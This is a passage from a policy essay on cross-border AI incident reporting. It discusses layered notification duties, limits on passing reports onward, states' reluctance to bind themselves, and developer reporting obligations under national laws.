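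Onward transfer can follow the same division. A contact point would have to forward a first notice to other affected countries within a day, but could forward a full report only with the sender's consent. Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, which marks documents with a colour to show how far recipients may pass them on. The marks have no legal force, but a country that ignores them soon stops receiving valuable information. Under a layered duty, that country would still receive first notices, so its hospitals and ministries would not be left without warnings.

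The division doesn't fully solve the problem. A government may still think that even a first notice is too damaging to send to a rival. Chinese and American agencies might also suspect each other of using incident reports to find weak systems. At first, the arrangement would probably work best among countries that already exchange cybersecurity warnings.

### Whether states will bind themselves

Governments have already accepted duties to notify one another in other fields. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the nuclear accident convention alongside treaties on civil aviation, safety at sea and climate change. But governments adopted the nuclear convention only after a disaster, and it leaves the country where an accident happens to judge whether it must notify others.

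The sceptics also have more recent evidence. The United States rejected the latest amendments to the health regulations. The dispute over the EU portal may be a worse sign. EU governments already share a court and a cybersecurity agency, and most share a currency, yet six refused to put their companies' incident reports in one place. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several also cited national security.

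Most of the duty falls on developers, and a country can impose that part without a treaty. Australia could make its planned reporting duty a condition of selling a model there. If Canada and Japan passed laws with the same reporting form and 72-hour deadline, a developer would in practice face one duty, even without an agreement between the two governments. California could add a sentence to SB 53 requiring developers to notify the contact point of any affected country, although the federal government might object that foreign affairs are its responsibility. Small markets have the least leverage under this approach. A developer could decide that leaving Kenya is easier than complying with Kenyan law, so smaller countries would do better to copy a larger country's text than to write their own.

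Governments would still have to accept some duties themselves, mainly to name a contact point and forward first notices. Public comparison may push them a little. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have a reporting channel, whether it covers near misses, whether institutions have formal arrangements for sharing incident information, and whether they have published records of specific incidents since 2024. A country could also publish how long its office took to forward each notice. After September 2026, Australia's figure for its own internal handling would be nine days.
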